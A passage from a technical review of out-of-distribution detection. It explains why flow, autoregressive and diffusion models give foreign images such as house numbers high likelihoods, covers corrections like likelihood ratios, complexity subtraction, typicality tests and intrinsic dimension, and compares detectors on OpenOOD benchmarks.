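where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's Gaussian and the $\alpha$ values depend on its weights. The expression cannot be negative, whatever the weights. The analysis also predicts that making images greyer should raise their likelihood, because it shrinks their variance, and an experiment confirmed this for both datasets.

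Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is crude. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) that it effectively replaces the model with a single Gaussian, although datasets such as FashionMNIST contain several distinct groups. The calculation for the constant-stretch flow also ignores how the network's shifts depend on the image, which reduces the flow to a linear map. The claim that the gap is positive for any weights therefore depends on these simplifications.

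Kamoi and Kobayashi gave the flow's latent distribution one peak for each class. When they trained Glow on only trousers and sneakers, the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 with one peak to 2,680 with two. But when they trained a one-peak model on trousers alone, the digits averaged only 1,792. A single class should suit a single peak, so a mismatch between the numbers of peaks and classes cannot fully explain why flows give foreign images high likelihoods.

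### Local image statistics

Kirichenko and colleagues examined what flows actually learn from images. Their flows consist of coupling layers, which divide the pixels into two sets, often like the black and white squares of a chessboard. A layer leaves one set, $a$, unchanged and uses a neural network to compute a shift $t(a)$ and a scale $s(a)$ from it. It then transforms the other set, $b$:

$$
b' = (b + t(a)) \odot e^{s(a)}
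$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries pairwise. The layer adds the sum of the $s(a)$ values to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies $b'$, and the Gaussian term penalises large outputs. The layer can satisfy both demands only if $-t(a)$ predicts $b$ accurately. If the prediction for a pixel is off by 0.1, multiplying the error by 10 gives an output of 1 and adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood. If it is off by 0.01, the layer can multiply by 100 and add 4.6.

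A pixel is easiest to predict from its neighbours, which usually have similar colours in any picture. A flow trained on clothes can therefore predict the pixels of a handwritten digit, especially in its black background. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to prevent this by narrowing the network that computes the shift and scale. Handwritten digits then became less likely than clothes, but house numbers remained slightly more likely than CelebA faces.

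They also proved that the training objective does not determine the likelihood of foreign images. For any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, another density exists that has the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the foreign ones. The proof takes probability from regions away from the training images and moves it to small neighbourhoods of the foreign images. Raising the likelihood of cats and dogs must lower it somewhere, but that could be on random noise rather than horses. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 flow to give faces a low likelihood, it did so, but it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

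Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) tested the account more directly in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. They built a model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away, and compared it with a full PixelCNN. They trained both models on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension |
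|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The wider view helps on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on foreign images. A detector needs this kind of difference, but it amounts to only 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image. In the full model, the house numbers have an advantage of 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 3,040 bits per image, and almost all of it comes from local structure.

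Simple images are easy to predict locally and compress well. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured an image's complexity by its losslessly compressed size. Across twelve datasets, this measure's correlation with log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The datasets included plain colours and pure noise, and these extremes probably inflate the correlation. But ranking images by compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 against house numbers, almost the same as Glow's 0.083.

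Some of the evidence fits both the account based on simplicity and the one based on low variance. When Serrà and colleagues simplified noise images by averaging ever larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose steadily, but averaging also lowers the variance. Making an image greyer lowers its variance, but it also makes the image simpler by bringing neighbouring pixels closer together in value.

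A better test is their set of plain images in random colours. Its pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, each have a variance of about 0.083, compared with 0.058 to 0.067 for CIFAR-10. If only the variance of individual pixels mattered, these images would score lower than CIFAR-10. Instead, they almost always scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.024 for Glow and 0.006 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. All the pixels in a plain image change together, which fits the correlation between neighbouring pixels that the model has learned. The full covariance matrices in the trace formula can represent this correlation, but the simplified calculation for the constant-stretch flow leaves it out.

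### Dividing out the background

Some explanations of the reversal are not specific to images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain it using typical sets in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, and other explanations involve intrinsic dimension, the choice of coordinates or estimation error. But if the cause is structure that all images share, a second model that captures only this structure might cancel out its effect.

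Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained such a background model on damaged copies of the training data, usually with 10–20% of the values replaced at random. The damage should destroy the objects in a picture but preserve general statistics such as the amount of black background. With $p_0$ for the background model, the score is

$$
s(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}
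$$

If the background and the objects are independent and both models describe the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels in the ratio. With PixelCNN++, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothes from handwritten digits, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

The likelihood ratio did less well on DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a model on short sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, a general property of genomes that does little to identify the class. The ratio reduced this dependence but raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, which was still better than the other methods they tested. Detection was generally harder for bacteria closely related to the known classes.

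The ratio can also cause false alarms on unusual ID images. Among the clothing images, rare designs such as striped dresses scored lowest. The amount of damage also needs tuning. Ren and colleagues tuned it on OOD examples from different datasets or bacterial classes than those in the final test, and they report that simulated examples can be used instead.

### Subtracting complexity

The method of Serrà and colleagues needs no second neural network. They subtract the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

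$$
S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)
$$

Here a higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD. The score is again a likelihood ratio, with the compressor in place of the background model, because a compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$.

Zhang and colleagues used their local model for the same purpose, scoring images by the ratio of the full model's likelihood to the local model's. The table compares the AUROCs. The complexity correction uses the image compressor FLIF, and the figures for the likelihood alone are from PixelCNN++. A dash means that the papers give no result.

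| Training data and foreign data | Likelihood alone | Background ratio | Complexity correction, Glow | Complexity correction, PixelCNN++ | Full-to-local ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.083 | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.624 | – | 0.863 | 0.776 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | – | 0.736 | 0.535 | – |

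All the corrections fix the two famous reversals, but CIFAR-100 remains hard to distinguish from CIFAR-10. On this pair, the complexity correction with PixelCNN++ is barely better than chance, while the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.879 in the outlier-exposure experiments. Glow's higher score of 0.736 may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from the training images. By that method, CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the expected 0.5, so part of the apparent detection may reflect overfitting to the training images.

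Detection also depends on the compressor. At telling clothes from handwritten digits, Glow's AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The correction can also make detection worse. With PixelCNN++ and FLIF, it lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

The full-to-local ratio has the best results in the table, and it uses a model of local structure instead of random damage or a general-purpose compressor. But Zhang and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-100, the hardest case, arguing that CIFAR-100 shares classes with CIFAR-10. Their comparison also understates the complexity correction on CelebA, because the 0.736 it lists for the Glow version is Serrà and colleagues' result for CIFAR-100.

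Diffusion models, a newer type of generative model that produces images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods and proposes a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, with results comparable to those of other leading generative detectors.

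Kirichenko and colleagues changed the input instead of correcting the score. They trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, rather than on pixels. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.9999, and against house numbers it rose from 0.060 to 0.733. The features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so the smaller input alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, EfficientNet learned its features from labelled images, and one of the main attractions of generative detectors is that they do not need labels.

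## Why high density does not mean typical of the data

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training images, but samples drawn from it never look like house numbers. Both can be true because the likelihood of an image is a density, and probability is density multiplied by volume. A region with a very high density can contain almost no probability if it is small enough.

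### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

A Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the centre, but practically no samples fall anywhere near it. A sample's squared distance from the centre, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that each average 1, so it is usually close to 1,000. The distance itself is therefore usually about 31.6, and about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre. Since the log-density is a constant minus $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$, it is about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower at a typical sample than at the centre.

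Volume explains this. Moving from a distance of 15.8 to 31.6 divides the density by about $10^{163}$, but it multiplies the volume of a thin shell at that distance by about $10^{301}$. A detector that flags low densities would rate the centre as the most normal input, although sampling would never produce it. Nalisnick and colleagues point to a similar case in images. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on a model of FashionMNIST, yet the model never generated one.

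### The typicality test

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples actually fall. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy $H$:

$$
\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon
$$

For the Gaussian above, the left side equals $\tfrac12\big|1000-\lVert x\rVert^2\big|$. With $\epsilon = 50$, the typical set is a shell between distances of 30.0 and 33.2 from the centre, which contains about 97% of the samples. The centre is far outside this shell because the left side is 500 there, well above $\epsilon$.

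Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images to estimate $H$.
2. Draw 50 random batches of $M$ images from held-out ID data, and measure how far each batch's average negative log-likelihood is from $H$.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these deviations.
4. Flag a new batch if its own deviation is larger.

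The test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The table shows the share of OOD batches it caught with Glow. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of ID batches.

| Training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
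| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Batches help because averaging over $M$ independent images shrinks the random spread by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. If foreign images differ from the ID average by one standard deviation, a single image is weak evidence, but the average of 25 images differs from it by five standard errors. This only works if the whole batch comes from one source, and a deployed classifier usually has to accept or reject each image separately.

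Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, applied the two-sided idea to single images by measuring each likelihood's distance from the ID median. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.16 to 0.69, but against CelebA it fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Checking both sides corrects a reversal but adds false alarms where low likelihood was already a good sign. They also point out that the guarantee that most samples are typical holds only in special cases, such as when coordinates are independent, and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent.

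Larger batches cannot help if the foreign images have the same average likelihood as the training data. For Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. Even in batches of 200, the CIFAR images deviated less from the training average than held-out faces did. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images.

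### Thin regions with high density

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe the small regions of high density by their local intrinsic dimension (LID). The LID at a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move and stay where the data concentrate. A circle drawn on a page has an LID of 1 at every point, although the page has two dimensions. Single-colour images have an LID of 3, one for each colour channel, while pure noise can vary in all 3,072 values of a small image.

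Their simplified example is a model in three-dimensional space that puts most of its probability on a flat sheet and a little on a distant line. Suppose the sheet and the line are each about 1 unit wide in their long directions and 0.0001 in their thin ones, and the line has a thousandth of the probability. The line's volume is a ten-thousandth of the sheet's, so its density is about ten times as high, but it produces only one sample in a thousand. This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. If the foreign images had more dimensions than the training images, a high density would give them a lot of probability, and the model would generate them.

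Kamkari and colleagues estimate the LID from the generative model itself, because there are no OOD samples to measure. For a flow, which turns noise into an image, they count the independent changes to the noise that noticeably alter the image. For a diffusion model, they use the gradient of the log-density of slightly noisy images. This gradient points back towards the region where the data concentrate, at right angles to it, so they count its independent directions and subtract that number from the total number of dimensions. They set the cut-off for a noticeable change using a simpler estimate on the training data.

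The detector classifies an image as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID) are high enough. There is little probability near an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but it lies in a region with few dimensions. The table gives the AUROC for the likelihood alone and for the two-part test.

| Training data | Foreign data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two-part | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two-part |
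|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The test fixes the well-known reversals without a second model or a compressor, though it remains weak on CelebA. Unlike the older corrections, it also does not hurt detection in the last row. On the same flow, the complexity correction lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771, and the ratio to a background model lowered it to 0.302.

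However, Kamkari and colleagues computed these figures in a way that favours their method. With two thresholds, many combinations give the same false alarm rate, and the reported AUROC uses the best combination at each rate. A user without OOD examples could not identify that combination. Setting the LID threshold to zero turns the test back into the plain likelihood test, so by this measure the two-part test can never do worse than likelihood alone.

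### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to the use of density even when the model has no errors. Their argument starts from the fact that one can describe the same object by different numbers. If an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into $z = f(x)$, no information is lost, but the density changes because $f$ stretches some regions and compresses others. In one dimension, for an increasing $f$:

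$$
p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}
$$

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so a density detector would flag 0.1 first. If we change the coordinate to $z = x^2$, the cumulative distribution function of $x$, the density becomes $2x/(2x) = 1$ everywhere and the detector can no longer rank the points. The typicality test also fails, because every point has the average log-density. If we use $z = x^4$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.62 at $x = 0.9$, so the original ranking reverses.

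The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates produces densities with that ranking. In two or more dimensions, one can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. So even a perfect model of the true density is not enough to identify outliers. One also needs a reason to think that density in the chosen coordinates matches human ideas of what is unusual, and pixel values were not chosen for that purpose.

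The theorem shows that density can succeed only under an assumption that researchers rarely state. It does not imply that density must fail on real images, because these come in fixed coordinates. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor $f'(x)$ cancels. The background models and compressors of the previous section have this advantage, but each is an implicit guess about what the outliers look like. The LID also does not change under a smooth invertible map, although its numerical estimate can, because the estimate depends on a cut-off for small changes.

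### Small errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models rather than to the use of density. They assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution never produces an image of a house number. If so, such images have zero density under that distribution, and no invertible change of coordinates can raise a zero density above a positive one. Le Lan and Dinh had already doubted this assumption, because adding any Gaussian noise to the data gives every possible image a positive density.

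Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary criterion. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. A sequence of 100 heads is therefore atypical, yet it is $3^{25}$ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. By the reasoning behind the typicality test, the removed sequence would then count as OOD, although nothing is unusual about it.

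In their own explanation, a tiny error in the model is enough to make foreign images more probable than genuine ones. Suppose the true distribution covers a million images equally and gives 100 foreign images zero probability. If a model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any genuine image. The average log-likelihood of genuine images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, and a foreign image appears on average once in 10,000 samples, so neither the training loss nor inspecting the samples would reveal the error.

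The real gap is much larger, since the average house-number image was about $10^{994}$ times as likely under the model as the average CIFAR-10 image. For the model to generate house numbers only rarely, CIFAR-like images must outnumber them by more than that factor. This is possible because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and smooth pictures make up a tiny fraction of them.

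### Which account fits the evidence

All these accounts are consistent with a model giving out-of-distribution images a high density but never generating them, so observing this is not evidence for one account over another. They differ on whether the true data distribution also gives these images a high density or only the model does.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on images of clothes and tested both on images of printed letters. The typicality test caught 1% of the letter batches with the PixelCNN, even at 25 images per batch, and 99% with the autoencoder at only two images per batch. If the result depended only on the true distribution of clothes, two accurate models should agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to give particular OOD images a low likelihood, and the likelihood of ID images stayed high. The training data therefore do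 not require OOD images to get a higher likelihood than ID images, which supports the view that this reversal is an error of the model.

A correct density can also be high for unusual images. Wang and colleagues trained models on samples from a variational autoencoder whose density they could approximate. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's internal code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian. These outliers tended to have a higher density than ordinary samples under the original autoencoder, so a perfect copy of it would also have shown the reversal. This case differs from that of CIFAR-10 and house numbers, because the autoencoder can produce the outliers itself, while collecting more CIFAR-10 photographs seems unlikely ever to yield a house number.

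Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because out-of-distribution images also have higher likelihoods than the model's own samples. This comparison shows that high density does not imply high probability under the model, but it cannot show whether the model assigns the right density to out-of-distribution images. Poor fit and low dimensionality are complementary explanations. A model can assign high density to a low-dimensional region with almost no increase in training loss, and the local image statistics that flows learn explain why this error occurs on smooth images such as house numbers. The claim that house numbers are likely but atypical under the true CIFAR-10 distribution has the least support.

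Wang and colleagues also found the reversal in a plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels, which had an AUROC of 0.02 against images of house numbers. They then used this Gaussian to predict each pixel from the earlier ones and checked whether the prediction errors were correlated, which they should not be for ID images. This simple check raised the AUROC to 0.95. But it reached only 0.60 on CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10, which suggests that scores on the usual tests depend mostly on sensitivity to texture.

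### Detectors built on diffusion models

Most detectors based on diffusion models do not use the likelihood. A common method adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The model has learned to restore only ID images, so it should restore others badly. In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, this reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.970 for clothes against handwritten digits and 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, although it relied on a separate pretrained network to measure the difference.

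Like likelihood, the method can fail on simple OOD images, because they can be easy to restore. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note in *DUO* that diffusion models sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs as well as ID inputs or better. They therefore add a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are during denoising. They report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest earlier methods, with much less computation. *EigenScore* (2025) instead uses the covariance of the denoiser's estimate, which describes the uncertainty in recovering the clean image from a noisy one.

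Other detectors follow an image through many noise levels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes methods that skip the reconstruction and examine the path an image takes as noise is added. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) compare the noisy image with the denoised one at every level. Their detector, DISC, records differences in pixel values, structure, perceived similarity, texture and frequency. It joins these into one vector, which a standard anomaly detector fitted to ID vectors turns into a single score.

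With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.826, higher than reconstruction error alone (0.753) but slightly lower than the Mahalanobis detector (0.842). On ImageNet, DISC reached 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector tested. The OOD sets include some covariate shifts, such as mirrored CIFAR-10 images and corrupted ImageNet images, which not every detector is meant to flag.

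DISC is also meant to identify the kind of shift, so that a user can clean up a corrupted image but collect labels for a new class. Given labelled examples of each kind, a small network trained on DISC's vectors identified the kind correctly for 62% of images in the ImageNet test, against 34% when trained on the combined scores of the classifier-based detectors. On CIFAR-10 the results were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%. DISC must run the denoiser at many noise levels for each image, while most of the classifier-based detectors need only one pass through the network.

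## The gap between near and far shifts on benchmarks

The papers that introduced the detectors described so far used different networks and test sets, so their results are hard to compare. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, evaluates detectors on the same networks and test sets. Version 1.5 has four ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and the smaller ImageNet-200) and pairs each with near-OOD and far-OOD test sets.

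For ImageNet-1K, the near sets are SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet classes, and NINCO, the hand-checked photographs that Müller and Hein used. The far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of wild species), Textures (close-ups of patterned surfaces) and OpenImage-O (varied everyday photographs). For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For CIFAR-100, the test sets are the same, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100.

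### Dividing by content or by difficulty

According to Park and colleagues, OpenOOD separates near from far by image content for the CIFAR datasets, but by measured difficulty for ImageNet, whose classes are too varied for a clear division by content. Part of the gap on ImageNet therefore results from the grouping itself, since the sets that are harder for detectors are the ones classed as near.

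The CIFAR results avoid this circularity. Krumpl and colleagues ran 23 detectors, including their own PRISM, on OpenOOD's CIFAR networks. The table averages the detectors' AUROCs within each group of test sets. The researchers added the "extreme" group themselves, using industrial images and microscope images of tissue.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-10: extreme | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | CIFAR-100: extreme |
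|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.803 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.839 | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.822 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.881 | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.741 | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| PRISM | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.992 | 0.741 | 0.885 | 0.972 |

For the softmax baseline, the gap between near and far is only 0.027 on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the far sets are slightly harder than the near ones. On ImageNet-1K, its gap is 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the network. The choice of test sets cannot fully explain these differences, because Mahalanobis++ and PRISM do clearly better on the far sets than on the near ones for both CIFAR datasets.

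Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the circularity by measuring how far apart two datasets are before running any detector. They use CLIP to compare the images with each other and with the names of the known classes, then cluster the test sets into near, mid and far groups. A test set's group depends partly on the training data. Images of house numbers, for example, fall in the mid group for networks trained on CIFAR but in the far group for networks trained on TinyImageNet.

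### How many OOD images pass

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 post-hoc detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test sets. The table shows results for one or two detectors of each type on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The last row adds the paper's own signal, PLUS, to the relative Mahalanobis distance, which gave the highest near-OOD AUROC on this network.

| Detector | What it uses | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 |
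|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | class probabilities | 0.735 | 81.9% | 0.860 | 51.7% |
| Energy | logits | 0.624 | 93.2% | 0.790 | 85.4% |
| ReAct | capped activations | 0.693 | 84.5% | 0.857 | 53.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | stored features | 0.739 | 70.7% | 0.907 | 32.3% |
| ViM | features and logits | 0.770 | 73.6% | 0.929 | 29.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | class means and scatter | 0.799 | 65.6% | 0.933 | 24.9% |
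| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, minus a global distance | 0.800 | 65.7% | 0.926 | 28.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with PLUS | a second, class-specific distance | 0.815 | 63.2% | 0.924 | 27.9% |

Out of 1,000 near-OOD images, the softmax baseline accepts about 819, and the combination in the last row still accepts 632. Out of 1,000 far-OOD images, the baseline accepts 517 and the combination accepts 279.

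Results are similar on other networks. The best combination for near-OOD images accepts 613 out of 1,000 on ResNet-50 and 608 on Swin-T, a small transformer. The best partner for PLUS differs between networks, so a user without OOD examples could not be sure of picking it. Outside knowledge has not closed the gap either. InterNeg, the CLIP-based detector of Xu and colleagues, still accepted 654 out of 1,000.

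The two near sets differ greatly in difficulty, which the averages don't show. For the relative Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16, the AUROC is 0.728 on SSB-hard but 0.872 on NINCO. The far sets range from 0.894 on Textures to 0.961 on iNaturalist, so NINCO is much closer in difficulty to Textures than to SSB-hard. Much of the near-far gap on ImageNet therefore comes from SSB-hard.

### Overlapping scores and shared features

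An AUROC of 0.80 may sound respectable, but it is compatible with accepting two thirds of the OOD images. To see why, suppose that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the ID mean is $d$ standard deviations higher. Then

$$
\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)
$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. The second formula holds because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean.

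The softmax baseline's far-OOD AUROC of 0.860 corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.53 and a predicted FPR95 of 55%, close to the measured 51.7%. Its near-OOD AUROC of 0.735 corresponds to a $d$ of 0.89 and a predicted FPR95 of 78%, against a measured 81.9%. An FPR95 of 5% would require a $d$ of 3.29, or an AUROC of 0.99. Small AUROC gains around 0.80 therefore still leave most near-OOD images above the threshold.

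Shin and Kim attribute the overlap to shared features. A fox activates many of the features that a network uses to recognise dogs, while a close-up of woven cloth activates few of them. Most detectors measure overall confidence or distance from the training data, so they give the fox a score similar to a dog's.

PLUS therefore looks for smaller departures within the predicted class. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions most active in the training images. It computes the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, using only that class's scatter, and adds this distance to an existing detector's score at half weight.

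The addition raised the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks tested. On ViT-B/16, it raised Mahalanobis++ from 0.799 to 0.811, but using 16 random directions instead gave 0.796, no better than the original detector. This fits the explanation, since the useful signal lies in directions characteristic of the class. The autoencoder may not be essential, because directions from an ordinary principal component analysis of each class worked slightly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, though worse on ResNet-50.

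PLUS helps least when the original detector is already good. On ViT-B/16, it raised the softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC by 0.046 but the relative Mahalanobis distance's by only 0.015. It also lowered the far-OOD AUROC of Mahalanobis++ from 0.933 to 0.923, partly because the class-specific distance is weak by itself on the Textures dataset. A pure texture contains no object, so it may differ little from the predicted class in the selected directions.

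Park and colleagues found a similar gradation in the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. On ImageNet-1K, the largest curvature was 702 for ID images, 1,171 for near-OOD images and 1,972 for far-OOD images.

### When very distant inputs pass

A detector can do worse on distant inputs than on near ones, as the extreme-OOD tests of Krumpl and colleagues show. On the CIFAR-10 network, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.862 against CIFAR-100, whose animals and vehicles resemble the training data, but only 0.784 against industrial images. At the usual threshold, it accepted 51% of the CIFAR-100 images and 61% of the industrial ones.

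PRISM and two other detectors that use several layers of the network separated the industrial images from CIFAR-10 perfectly. The network's early layers therefore respond differently to the industrial images, but much of that difference is missing from the logits. The theorem of Hein and colleagues already gave a reason to distrust logits far from the training data.

Using early layers makes near-OOD inputs harder to detect, because they share colours, edges and textures with the training data. On SSB-hard with a ResNet-50, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.755 for the relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the last features. A developer who expects both near- and far-OOD inputs may need two detectors, and then has to decide how many false alarms to allow from each.

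### Rankings that change with the network and the data

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. The table shows AUROCs from Shin and Kim on ImageNet-1K. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

| Detector | ResNet-50: near | ResNet-50: far | ViT-B/16: near | ViT-B/16: far | Swin-T: near | Swin-T: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.863 |
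| GEN | 0.769 | 0.898 | 0.763 | 0.914 | 0.790 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.624 | 0.790 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.465 | 0.446 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.752 | 0.915 |

On ResNet-50, ASH is the best of the 18 original detectors on both near and far sets, and the original Mahalanobis detector is the worst. On the two transformers, ASH is close to chance or below it, while the Mahalanobis detector does well. GEN is never the best on far sets but is always close to the best, which may matter more to someone without OOD data for choosing a detector.

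Training matters even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues also tested the energy score on a ResNet-50, but with published weights from a newer training recipe. Its AUROC, averaged equally over near, far and extreme sets, was 0.417. On Shin and Kim's network, the AUROC was 0.759 on the near sets and 0.895 on the far sets. Even an AUROC of zero on the extreme sets would give that network an average of 0.551. The extreme images therefore cannot explain the whole drop, and the most likely cause is the difference in training.

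Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a more systematic test from Krumpl's group, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026). It compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe, using eight OOD datasets. No detector was best for every recipe. Average detection AUROC rose with classification accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that reach higher accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images.

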